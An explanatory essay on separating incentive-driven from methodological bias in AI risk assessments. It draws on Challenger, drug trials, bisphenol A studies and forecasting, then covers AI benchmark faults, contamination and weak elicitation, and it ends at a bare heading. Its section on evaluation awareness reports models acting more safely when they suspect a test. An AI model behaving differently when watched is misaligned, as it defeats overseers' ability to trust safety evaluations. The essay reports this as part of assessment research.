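# Telling incentive-driven bias from methodological bias in AI risk assessments

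## What bias in a risk assessment is, and why its cause matters

An AI risk assessment is an attempt to establish what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave and how much harm its use could cause. Companies publish assessments of the systems they develop, and government institutes, universities and private testing organisations produce others. Sometimes many assessments are biased, meaning that they err in the same direction. *Incentive-driven bias* is error that exists because the assessors, or the people who pay or employ them, stand to gain from a particular answer, whether or not anyone intends it. *Methodological bias* comes from relying on models, data, tests or a working culture that would mislead anybody, so it would remain even if nobody had anything to gain.

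An invented case shows how hard it can be to tell the two kinds of bias apart. Before releasing a new model, a company's staff ask it 20 times for help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. They get usable help once (5%) and report that the model is safe to release. An outside tester also makes 20 attempts and gets usable help four times (20%). One reader notes that every week of delay costs the company money, and concludes that the company found the answer it wanted. Another notes that the company typed plain questions, while the tester let the model search the web and try again after a failure, and concludes that the company used a weak test. The two rates alone don't support one explanation over the other.

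A real disagreement of this form became public in 1986, after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle near 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it near 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman offered two explanations and did not choose between them. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the number, which would mean they hardly communicated with their engineers.

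### Error, bias and scatter

An assessment's error is its estimate minus the true value, so a positive error is an overstatement. If the true rate of dangerous help in the invented case is 10%, the company's estimate of 5% has an error of −5 percentage points, and the outside tester's estimate of 20% has a larger error of +10. The sign depends on whether the estimate is of danger or safety, because understating danger means overstating safety.

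We can learn little about an assessor from a single error. *Bias* is the average error over many assessments, and *scatter* is the spread around that average. An assessor whose errors on four models are −6, −4, −5 and −5 has a bias of −5 and little scatter. An assessor whose errors are −12, +11, −9 and +10 has no bias, because the errors average to zero, but has so much scatter that each assessment is badly off. Averaging over more assessments reduces the effect of scatter but not bias.

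Usually nobody knows the truth when the assessments appear, and all that readers can observe is the gap between two claims. The truth drops out of that gap:

company's claim − tester's claim = company's error − tester's error

A gap of −15 points could therefore mean that the company's estimate is 15 points too low, that the tester's is 15 points too high, or some combination of the two. Any error that both assessors share cancels out of the gap, so two assessors who agree perfectly may both be far from the truth.

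### Claims about capability and claims about risk

A capability claim is about what a model can do under stated conditions, while a risk claim is about harm, which also depends on who will use the model, what safeguards surround it and how it tends to behave. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that proof that a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt the task or whether the way it is deployed would allow the feared consequences. The paper adds that the limits of testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a hidden dangerous capability exists.

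The same capability score can also be too high for one purpose and too low for another. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of programming problems. A customer may find that it completes 55% of the messier jobs in her own firm, so as advertising the score has an error of +15 points. A skilled attacker with better tools and weeks to experiment may get the same model through 85% of comparable problems, so as a warning the score has an error of −15 points. A commercial stake should push a developer's advertised scores up and its estimates of danger down, so anyone who alleges such a bias has to specify which kind of claim they mean.

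### How assessors produce an AI assessment

Most assessments start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Testers run the model through a *scaffold*, meaning the software, prompts and tools that let it do things like search the web, run code or check its own work. They then have to decide how much effort to put into *elicitation*, which means getting the model's best performance. Too little elicitation understates the model's capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and tool use as ways to "avoid underestimating model capabilities".

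Small shortfalls in elicitation can compound. If nine separate settings each retain 95% of a model's full performance, together they retain 63%, and at 90% each they retain 39%. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives this arithmetic as an illustration and warns that real settings interact and can make up for one another. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which systems may change their behaviour when they recognise a test, which makes the result a weaker guide to ordinary use.

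The developer usually publishes its findings in a system card, a document that describes a new model's properties and risks. Some developers also publish a *risk report*, an argument about how dangerous their models are, with the supporting evidence. A test result from the model's own developer is a *self-reported score*, and a result on the same test from another organisation is a *third-party score*. An outside evaluator is any such organisation, whether a government institute, a non-profit or a private firm. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies have inside access but lack the credibility of a disinterested party, and that outsiders, who may be free of conflicts of interest, often lack the access they need to judge the risk. A developer that gives outsiders access can still influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

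### Four sources of a gap

A *stake* is whatever an assessor stands to gain or lose from the answer, such as revenue, a permitted release, funding, access or reputation. The company in the invented case only needed to stop after 20 plain questions, without falsifying anything. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) contends more generally that developers' evaluations are "scoped to confirm launch readiness rather than maximize failure discovery". Outsiders also have stakes, which can bias them in opposite directions. A tester may build a reputation by finding danger, or may soften a finding to keep the company's cooperation.

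A biased method shifts the results of everyone who uses it away from the truth, and away from the results of people who use other methods. Gringras and Salahshoor looked for this kind of bias in academic research, where authors typically have no model to sell. They identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and, where they could, measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best public model at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, about 1.3 times the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later Claude Opus 4.5. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts nonetheless drew conclusions about "AI" as a category, so a reader who takes them at face value will probably underrate current systems. Gringras and Salahshoor allege no bad faith and do not know why researchers chose the models they did, though slow publication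 and lack of access are possible reasons. They did not rerun the tests on newer models. They criticise the field's incentives as well as its reporting norms, so this is an imperfect example of purely methodological bias.

Selecting among honest results can produce a biased estimate. Suppose the true rate of dangerous help is 10% and the company runs its 20-question test fairly five times. If it publishes only the lowest result, the published rate will average about 3%. This *selection effect* arises whenever people publish or act on only the most favourable of several estimates. A stake in the result is one reason to do this, but an innocent rule for picking the "best" run would have the same effect. An assessor may also deliberately err in one direction. A tester who considers a missed danger much worse than a false alarm will report the higher of two plausible figures. This *uneven cost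 of error* can produce a steady overstatement of danger even when the tester gains nothing from it.

Chance explains more of the difference between small tests than most readers expect. If the true rate of dangerous answers is 10%, a tester who makes 20 attempts will see none about 12% of the time. About one time in ten, two equally careful testers will differ as much as those in the invented case, with one seeing at most one dangerous answer and the other seeing at least four. More attempts would reduce the differences due to chance, but not those due to the other three sources.

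### When an incentive turns into a culture

A stake in the outcome can shape the method used to assess risk, so the two sources of bias are not always separate. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, traces this at NASA, where political and budgetary decisions turned a technical culture into a "culture of production" that put cost and schedule beside engineering. Everyone at the agency knew that hot gas had eroded the rubber seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights, so concealment does not explain what followed. Each safe return strengthened the belief that such erosion was acceptable.

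After the Challenger accident, the managers responsible were transferred or retired early, and NASA rewrote its procedures. Seventeen years later it lost the shuttle Columbia to another known defect, foam that broke off the fuel tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that dangerous aspects of the 1986 culture remained unchanged, and warned that retirements, resignations and transfers alone could not solve the problem. The case is weak evidence that a culture can outlive the incentives behind it, because the pressure on budget and schedule had persisted too.

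Studies in much smaller settings show more cleanly that behaviour can outlast the incentive that produced it. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness increased, and it did not fall again after the centres dropped the fine. In the laboratory experiment in *Habits of Virtue*, people first played repeated games whose rules either supported cooperation or did not. The habits they formed carried over to single games in which those rules no longer applied. Both settings are very different from an engineering organisation.

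Incentives can bias a field even if no individual researcher responds to them. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models competing laboratories whose members never cheat. Laboratories that publish more have their methods copied more often. Careless methods yield more publishable results, so they spread and false findings multiply. A young researcher in such a field learns the poor method as the normal way to work, and could truthfully deny having any ulterior motive for using it.

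A practical test for choosing a remedy is whether the error would persist if the assessor no longer had a stake in the result. If not, the error is incentive-driven. An error that would persist is now methodological, even if money caused it twenty years ago, and investigators who look only for present motives will miss it.

### Different causes need different remedies

In the invented case, a regulator who accepts the first reader's view will take the test away from the company and give it to someone with nothing to gain. If the new assessor asks the same 20 plain questions, the test will still understate the risk. The understatement may be harder to notice, since two parties now agree. A regulator who accepts the second reader's view will require web search and repeated attempts but leave the company in charge. The company can then run the better test on an early version of the model, or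 run it several times and publish the most favorable result.

Brundage and colleagues give two separate reasons why developers' internal evaluations fall short. Companies are limited in their ability to understand and anticipate the risks of their systems, and their incentives are misaligned. They expect outside auditors to help with the first problem by bringing fresh perspectives, and with the second by being further from commercial pressure. Working for a different employer gives auditors that distance, but it doesn't guarantee a fresh perspective, because they may have trained in the same places as the company's staff and may use the same benchmarks. For example, *The Watchtower Imperative* observes that companies' internal red teams, the staff who try to make a model misbehave, consist mostly of adult technical professionals and test for failures that such people can imagine. An independent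 team of similar people would have the same blind spot.

The state of the science also limits outside assessors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the main gaps in evidence about AI reliability to the difficulty of evaluating capabilities and failures, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) attributes the shortcomings its reviewers found to the field rather than to Google DeepMind in particular. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that, for several kinds of dangerous capability, multiple-choice questions misrepresent how a model behaves in use. If so, they will do this for every organisation that relies on them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends third-party evaluation but concedes that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. Independence still matters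 because, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), when governments use a risk model to set thresholds, its legitimacy depends partly on whether people perceive the process as independent. Even a sound assessment from an interested party may therefore fail to resolve a dispute.

### A motive does not refute a claim

A reader who learns that an assessor has a stake in the result should give the report less weight, but the stake alone is no reason to believe the opposite of what the report says. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that a model is safe, and the assessor declares 95% of safe models safe but also, by mistake, 20% of dangerous ones. If this assessor declares the model safe, the reader should become 95% confident. If the assessor would declare every model safe regardless of the findings, the report is not evidence either way, and the reader should stay at 80%. The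 reader's confidence should fall below 80% only if the assessor is more likely to call a dangerous model safe than to call a safe one safe.

Feynman could reject management's figure of 1 in 100,000 on the flight record alone, without settling the question of motive. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that mature designs might fail 1 time in 50 and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. The estimates for the shuttle's main engines fit poorly with a simple ranking by self-interest. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines and had an obvious interest in their reputation, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. NASA's own engineers at the Marshall center put it at 1 in 300, and NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000.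 The manufacturer's engineers were therefore far more optimistic than NASA's engineers, but less optimistic than the managers of the agency buying the engines.

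## How a stake in the answer changes it without anyone lying

A company that wants a favourable answer can influence the result without inventing any numbers. It can leave unfavourable results unpublished, recheck only the results it dislikes, choose a forgiving test, or fund researchers who already use one. Most of the good evidence on these practices comes from medicine and toxicology, where parties with different interests have tested the same drugs and chemicals and have usually disclosed their funding.

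### False reporting

Outright fraud does happen. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008), in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, recount the case of Industrial Bio-Test, once one of the largest private testing laboratories in the United States. In 1983 a court convicted three of its men of doctoring data and sent them to prison. The Environmental Protection Agency told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 of the laboratory's tests, and the fraud cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved in the country.

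American regulators responded to misconduct of this kind with rules called Good Laboratory Practice, which cover record-keeping, equipment, the care of animals and the storage of raw data. The rules make it harder to fabricate a result. But Myers and colleagues point out that they set no standard for the design of a study or the sensitivity of its tests, so a laboratory can follow them all and still run an experiment that could never have detected the harm. An inspector can catch fraud by comparing the report with the raw data, but this check would miss the biases described below because the report would match the data.

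### Choosing which results to publish

In 2017 Lundh and colleagues published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The review drew on 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Only four papers had usable figures on harms, which matter most for a risk assessment, and the result was too imprecise to show a difference.

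The usual checks of study quality did not explain the gap. Random assignment and patient follow-up were no worse in industry's studies, and blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who is receiving which treatment, was better. However, their conclusions agreed less often with their results, which suggests that some conclusions were worded favourably.

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) compared trials of the same pair of drugs under different sponsors, to address the objection that companies pay for trials of drugs they already have reason to believe in, or compare them with weak rivals. The antidepressant Effexor, for example, beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49% more effective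 when its own manufacturer was a sponsor. The gap rose to 83% when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials, where a rival may be paying instead. A method that all drug companies shared could not easily produce this pattern, because which drug had the advantage depended on the sponsor.

Most of the sponsorship effect seems to arise after the trials end. Good results raised the chance of publication much more for a sponsored drug than for an unsponsored one. To estimate how many trials were missing, Oostrom took 163 antidepressant trials from a public registry and found results for 23%. In what Oostrom calls a back-of-the-envelope exercise, filling the gap with trials resembling the known unpublished ones shrank the effect by about 50% under one assumption and about 90% under another. Differences in dose, length and type of patient accounted for only about 4% of the effect, though the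 margin of error runs as high as 45%.

This may be why Cochrane's quality checks found so little. Reviewers can only apply a checklist to published studies, and every published trial may be sound while the set of them is misleading. The effect was smaller after 2005, when leading journals began to refuse trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Other transparency rules were introduced in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole decrease.

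### Checking unwelcome results harder than welcome ones

Suppose a company runs 200 safety tests and gets 10 false alarms and 10 false reassurances. Staff investigate every alarm and correct the 10 false ones, but they accept the reassuring results without checking them. Each correction is right, and the company has halved its errors, but the remaining 10 all understate the danger, so a record that was unbiased overall is now biased. The same thing would happen if a company surveyed its staff about a model's abilities and queried only the alarming replies.

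This channel is hard to document, because few people keep a record of the checks they didn't make. Some suggestive cases come from the dispute over whether bisphenol A (BPA) harms animals at doses close to those people receive. BPA, a chemical in polycarbonate plastic and food-can linings, mimics the hormone oestrogen. In *Large effects from small exposures*, vom Saal and Welshons (2006) argue that a finding of no effect means little without a positive control, a group of animals that receives a substance already known to have the effect. If those animals don't respond either, the experiment has failed.

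Two industry-funded studies did include a positive control, a potent oestrogenic drug, but the drug had no effect on anything they measured. Myers and colleagues report that the failure went unacknowledged in both articles, and that a government panel later rejected both studies as unusable. The researchers may simply have been careless, in which case they would have overlooked a failed control whatever the result, so the omission doesn't show that they would have looked harder at an alarming one.

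A researcher quoted in *The Toxic Origins of Disease* complained that the chemical industry hired corporate laboratories to repeat unwelcome BPA studies as soon as they appeared. Repeating experiments is good practice, and it biases the record only if nobody pays to repeat the studies whose results the industry likes.

People with nothing to sell can also check some studies more strictly than others. *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health* looked at how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had handled eight animal studies that reported harm at low doses. The agency set aside seven, for reasons such as too few doses, too few animals or unclear reporting. These are legitimate objections, but Myers and colleagues had earlier accused the FDA of overlooking serious flaws in industry's studies because those studies followed Good Laboratory Practice. If that is right,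 the agency's rule for sorting evidence favoured industry even though the agency had no commercial stake.

### Choosing a method known to give the wanted answer

By the end of 2004, researchers had published 115 animal studies of BPA at low doses. vom Saal (2005), in *Low-dose BPA*, sorted them by funder:

| Funding | Studies | Reported a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 104 | 94 (90%) |
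| Chemical industry | 11 | 0 |

Chance can't plausibly explain a split like this. The choice of animal probably contributed. vom Saal and Hughes (2005), in *An Extensive New Literature Concerning Low-Dose Effects of Bisphenol A*, found that many of the studies reporting no effect had used a strain of rat unsuited to research on oestrogen. According to Myers and colleagues, the strain, known as CD-SD, responds only to doses of an oestrogenic drug more than 100 times higher than women take in contraceptive pills. An animal that barely reacts to a powerful oestrogen is unlikely to react to a small dose of a weaker one such as bisphenol A.

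The choice of rat mattered to regulators because the FDA gave great weight to a study by Tyl and colleagues that used this rat and found no low-dose effects. The European Food Safety Authority confirms in its *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health* that it based the safe intake levels it set in 2007 and 2015 on rodent studies from the same group. It also suggests a less sinister reason for the long dispute, which is that few studies had been designed to detect low-dose effects.

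The evidence doesn't settle whether anyone chose the rat because it would show nothing. A government panel that reviewed the dispute said scientists should choose animals for their responsiveness, "not on convenience and familiarity", and a laboratory might well have kept using a familiar strain out of habit. Ten of the 21 studies that found no effect had government funding, so a null result did not require an industrial sponsor. Academic researchers may also find it easier to publish an effect than its absence, which would inflate the 90%. Vom Saal is also a party to the dispute, since his laboratory produced some of the first low-dose findings.

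A positive control can show that a test is insensitive without anyone having to prove a motive. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to give the same test to a model already known to have the dangerous ability. If a test of 20 plain questions doesn't detect the ability in that model, a clean result on a new model is only weak evidence that the new model lacks it.

Sponsors of drug trials can choose a comparison that favors their drug, as well as an insensitive test. Oostrom found that they tended to test their drugs against weaker competitors. Because she compared only trials of the same drugs, her figure of 49% excludes any advantage this gave them.

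### Funding people whose honest methods give it

In the 1970s many cardiologists believed that using drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks, but they disagreed about how to test the drugs. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a cautious group around Bernard Lown at Harvard who wanted to know whether patients lived longer, which takes years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who were enthusiastic about the drugs, measured whether a drug suppressed the irregular heartbeats, which takes days or weeks.

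Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker measure. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth, who held the same views before and after he worked with industry, published many papers and chaired an industry-convened conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. His measure became the default, even among researchers with no industry money. Eventually, researchers counted deaths in a large trial. According to Wiki Journal Club, 8.3% of patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 3.5% on placebo.

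Holman and Bruner built a simulation to check that selection alone could do this. Twenty researchers compare a drug that works 45% of the time with no treatment, which works 50% of the time. Each measures success slightly differently, so the drug looks better to some than to others. They run trials of whichever option they believe is better, share the data and revise their beliefs correctly. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer learns a method from an existing member, most often a productive one. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method overstates the drug's success by more than a set margin.

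A company's money can spread a flattering method without changing any researcher's mind. Suppose 20 researchers each run 75 trials a round, four of them use the flattering method, and a newcomer's chance of learning a method equals its share of all trials. The newcomer has a 20% chance of learning the flattering method. If the company pays for 100 more trials by each of the four, the chance rises to 37%.

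In the simulation, even modest funding from the company made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the better option. An independent agency that funded the most productive researchers made this worse, because the company's money had helped the researchers it favoured to qualify. The agency helped only when it ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity. If all the researchers began with the same method, the company had no basis for selecting among them. Beyermann, in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, therefore argues that rules on market access reduce the problem by limiting the variety of methods.

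The simulation proves that the mechanism is possible, not that it is common, and it assumes that the drug is the worse option. It does show why investigating individual researchers' integrity could miss the bias entirely. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, careless laboratories spread because they publish more, whereas in this simulation a sponsor decides which methods get the resources to spread. An AI developer could have a similar effect by giving access mainly to evaluators whose methods seldom find danger.

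### When the stake is a job or a reputation

Economic forecasters rarely sell what they forecast, but they have employers to please and reputations to build. *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters* (Ashiya, 2009) tested three theories of how these incentives might affect them, using 26 years of forecasts of Japanese economic growth from 53 institutions.

The *wishful expectations hypothesis* is that forecasters predict what their employers want. An earlier study of exchange rates found that Japanese exporters expected a weaker yen and importers a stronger one, in line with their interests. Banks, securities firms, insurers and trading companies all benefit from growth, while research institutes are fairly indifferent to it, so if the hypothesis were right, the institutes would have been the most pessimistic. Ashiya rejected the hypothesis because the institutes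 were more optimistic than the rest, and banks' forecasts for the following year were more pessimistic.

According to the *publicity hypothesis*, forecasters gain attention by being right when others are wrong, which gives them a reason to depart from the consensus even if it makes their forecasts less accurate. Ashiya expected this to affect research institutes most, since they benefit most from publicity, and trading companies least, since they use forecasts for internal planning. The institutes did make the most extreme forecasts, and the trading companies' forecasts for the following year were the closest to the consensus and the most accurate. The institutes also had the largest errors, but not by a statistically significant margin, so the evidence for the hypothesis is good but incomplete. This incentive can push forecasters in either direction, so it may add more scatter than bias.

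In the Japanese data, bold forecasts were less accurate than average, even among institutions in the same industry. The *signalling hypothesis* predicts the opposite, because weak forecasters would stay close to the consensus and only those confident in their own ability would depart from it.

Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, tested their own theory that forecasters bias their predictions to impress clients. If clients judge forecasters partly by how their predictions change before the outcome is known, a rational forecaster would sacrifice some accuracy to imitate the pattern typical of able forecasters. The forecasts were biased, but towards the patterns typical of forecasters with large errors. Forecasters would gain nothing by imitating those patterns, so Ehrbeck and Waldmann rejected their models and judged the data consistent with behavioural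 explanations, meaning ordinary errors of judgement. The result doesn't rule out every strategic motive, but it shows that a bias can be real even when a plausible account of who benefits from it is wrong.

### Who in AI gains from which error

The table lists the errors that would benefit each of the main parties to arguments about AI. The entries are inferred from each party's position and do not measure how far incentives have biased anyone.

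| Party | Error with the most obvious benefit | Error in another direction that could also pay |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Overstated capability, to win customers and investors; understated danger, to release a model | Overstated danger, when a frightening ability advertises a powerful product |
| Safety groups | Overstated danger, which supports grants, jobs and influence | Understated danger, to seem moderate to officials or companies |
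| Sceptics | Understated capability and danger, which protect a reputation for doubt | Overstated everyday harms, to draw attention away from talk of catastrophe |
| Governments | Understated danger, to attract investment | Overstated danger or foreign capability, to justify new powers or spending |
| Evaluators | Overstated capability or danger, since striking findings attract attention | Understated danger, to keep a developer's cooperation |

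Developers can benefit from alarming findings about their own models because, as Leicht observes in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, a finding that a model can scheme or could help with a cyberattack is also evidence that it is capable. Developers can promote such findings by choosing what to feature in system cards and whom to allow to run tests. Leicht adds that evaluators also have a reason to look for dramatic results, because a headline about what a model "could" do is almost as effective if the model does it 1% of the time as 50%. Many prominent evaluation organisations also share funders with the policy groups that campaign for more evaluation. That is a political weakness and a reason to check their results, but it isn't evidence that the results are wrong.

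The stakes in the table differ in kind as well as direction. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that the evidence of harmful bias is strongest for commercial sponsorship and researchers' financial interests. Everyone has beliefs and professional interests, but a sponsor's money amplifies one set of them across many studies. By this argument, readers should worry less about a sceptic's attachment to an old prediction than about a developer's control over a whole programme of testing. Safety groups are harder to classify because their members may hold sincere convictions and also draw salaries that depend on them.

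### Fixing the direction in advance

Every party in the table could gain from more than one kind of error. An analyst who waits to see the error before naming the motive can therefore find a motive for any error. If a developer understates danger, the analyst can say it wants to release its model, and if it overstates danger, the analyst can say it wants publicity.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's stake affects its estimates of danger. If it has no effect, an error is equally likely to be an understatement or an overstatement. If the reader has said in advance that an effect would produce understatement 90% of the time, finding an understatement should raise their confidence that the stake has an effect to 64%, and finding an overstatement should lower it to 17%. If the reader would have accepted either error as a sign of the effect, and thought them equally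 likely, their confidence should stay at 50% whichever they find.

Ashiya's tests were informative because each theory specified which institutions should err and how, and two of the three theories turned out to be wrong. A claim about an AI developer can be just as specific. If the developer wants both to sell a model and to get it released, its advertised coding scores should be too high and its estimates of dangerous biological ability too low. Both should be too low if its staff are poor at getting models to perform at their best, and too high if it profits from alarm.

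## How shared models, data and culture make separate assessors err together

Developers, safety groups and governments have different stakes in AI, but they will still make the same mistake if they rely on the same faulty test. Their agreement is therefore strong evidence only when they could easily have gone wrong in different ways.

### Counting independent assessors

The correlation between two assessors' errors, written r, is 0 if one assessor's error says nothing about the other's, and 1 if the errors rise and fall together perfectly. If n assessors have equally scattered errors and every pair has the same correlation, the number of independent assessors they are worth is:

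effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance, a standard measure of scatter. If each assessor's errors have variance v, the average of m independent estimates has variance v/m, and the average of n correlated estimates has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the value of m that makes these variances equal. For ten assessors with r = 0.6, m is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10/6.4, or about 1.6.

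| Assessors | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Recruiting more assessors soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. Even this number is too high when assessors share a bias, because correlation only measures errors that vary from one model to the next. If ten assessors all understate every model's ability by 5 points and otherwise err independently, r is 0 and the effective number is ten, but their average will still be 5 points too low.

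Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine language models from seven developers. Each model judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, making the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges.

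Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

### Faulty test questions

A wrong answer key usually makes models look less able than they are to everyone who uses the test. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the corrected version, released in June, fixed 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total. Scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed much the same, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Two organisations comparing their results on the old version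 could have agreed closely and noticed nothing wrong.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, had similar faults even though three experts had reviewed each problem before the set was released in 2024. OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that at least 59.4% had serious faults. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. Many of the tests rejected correct answers. One required a specific function name that wasn't given in the problem. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, was an error rate of 5–10%.

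OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too, and retracted the recommendation. Both benchmarks take their problems and tests from open-source projects, whose programmers wrote them for one another and not as exams, so switching benchmarks did not remove the cause of the faults. The faults in SWE-Bench Pro could also raise scores as well as lower them. For 9.4% of its tasks, the fault human reviewers named most often was incomplete tests, which could pass an unfinished solution.

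The choice of questions can distort comparisons even if every question is sound. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, kept only questions that five models had failed. This lowers those five models' scores, so anyone who uses the exam to compare them with a newer model will overstate the improvement.

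### Training on test material

Developers train models on large amounts of public text, which can include a benchmark's questions and answers. When it does, scores overstate the model's ability, and an independent tester will get the same inflated result as the developer because the answers are already in the model.

OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. All three could reproduce the original solutions or details of the text for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, it recalled a requirement that appeared in the software's later release notes but not in the problem.

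OpenAI did not estimate how many points this exposure added. Faulty tests lower scores on SWE-bench Verified and leaked answers raise them, so a reader can't tell from the score alone which error is larger. The two errors also interact, because a model that has memorized the original solution can produce the function name that the problem left out.

### Weak elicitation

Testers usually limit how many tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) a model can use on a task. A low limit understates ability, particularly on long tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect in cybersecurity by estimating the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the leading models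 from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had used the lower limit in its own earlier estimates, so it had also understated ability, even though it is a public body with no model to sell.

A low token limit can also hide progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. AISI found that, among models released over the previous year, the trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. When testers use different scaffolds, their results visibly disagree, which gives them a reason to investigate. A low limit shared by all testers creates no such disagreement, so the error is easier to miss.

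The effect varies by subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Larger compute limits improved results in mathematics, cybersecurity and some programming tasks, but on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. The cybersecurity tests also gave models feedback on whether they had succeeded and let them try again. Attackers can often tell whether a break-in has worked, but people using a model for other work may not get such feedback.

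### Evaluation awareness

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is, whoever runs the test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control a simulated robot, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous runs in which it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous runs. This doesn't prove that suspicion made the model more careful, since the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look most like tests. *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one run the model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be correct, but followed the instruction.

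Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give mixed results. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* reports that adding or deleting remarks about being tested in the written reasoning of eight models changed their behaviour only slightly. But deleting a remark may not remove the model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic instead suppressed internal signals associated with that recognition, as the blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Its model then cooperated somewhat more often with harmful instructions, which suggests that ordinary tests had overstated its safety. Anthropic also offered an innocent explanation, which is that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in real use as well as in tests.

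Further training can make the problem worse. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that one version of an openly published model mentioned being tested roughly twice as often as an earlier version, which differed only in having about three fewer weeks of one stage of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because a leading model so often said it suspected it was being tested. This avoided adding another apparently independent reassurance to the record.

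### AI judges

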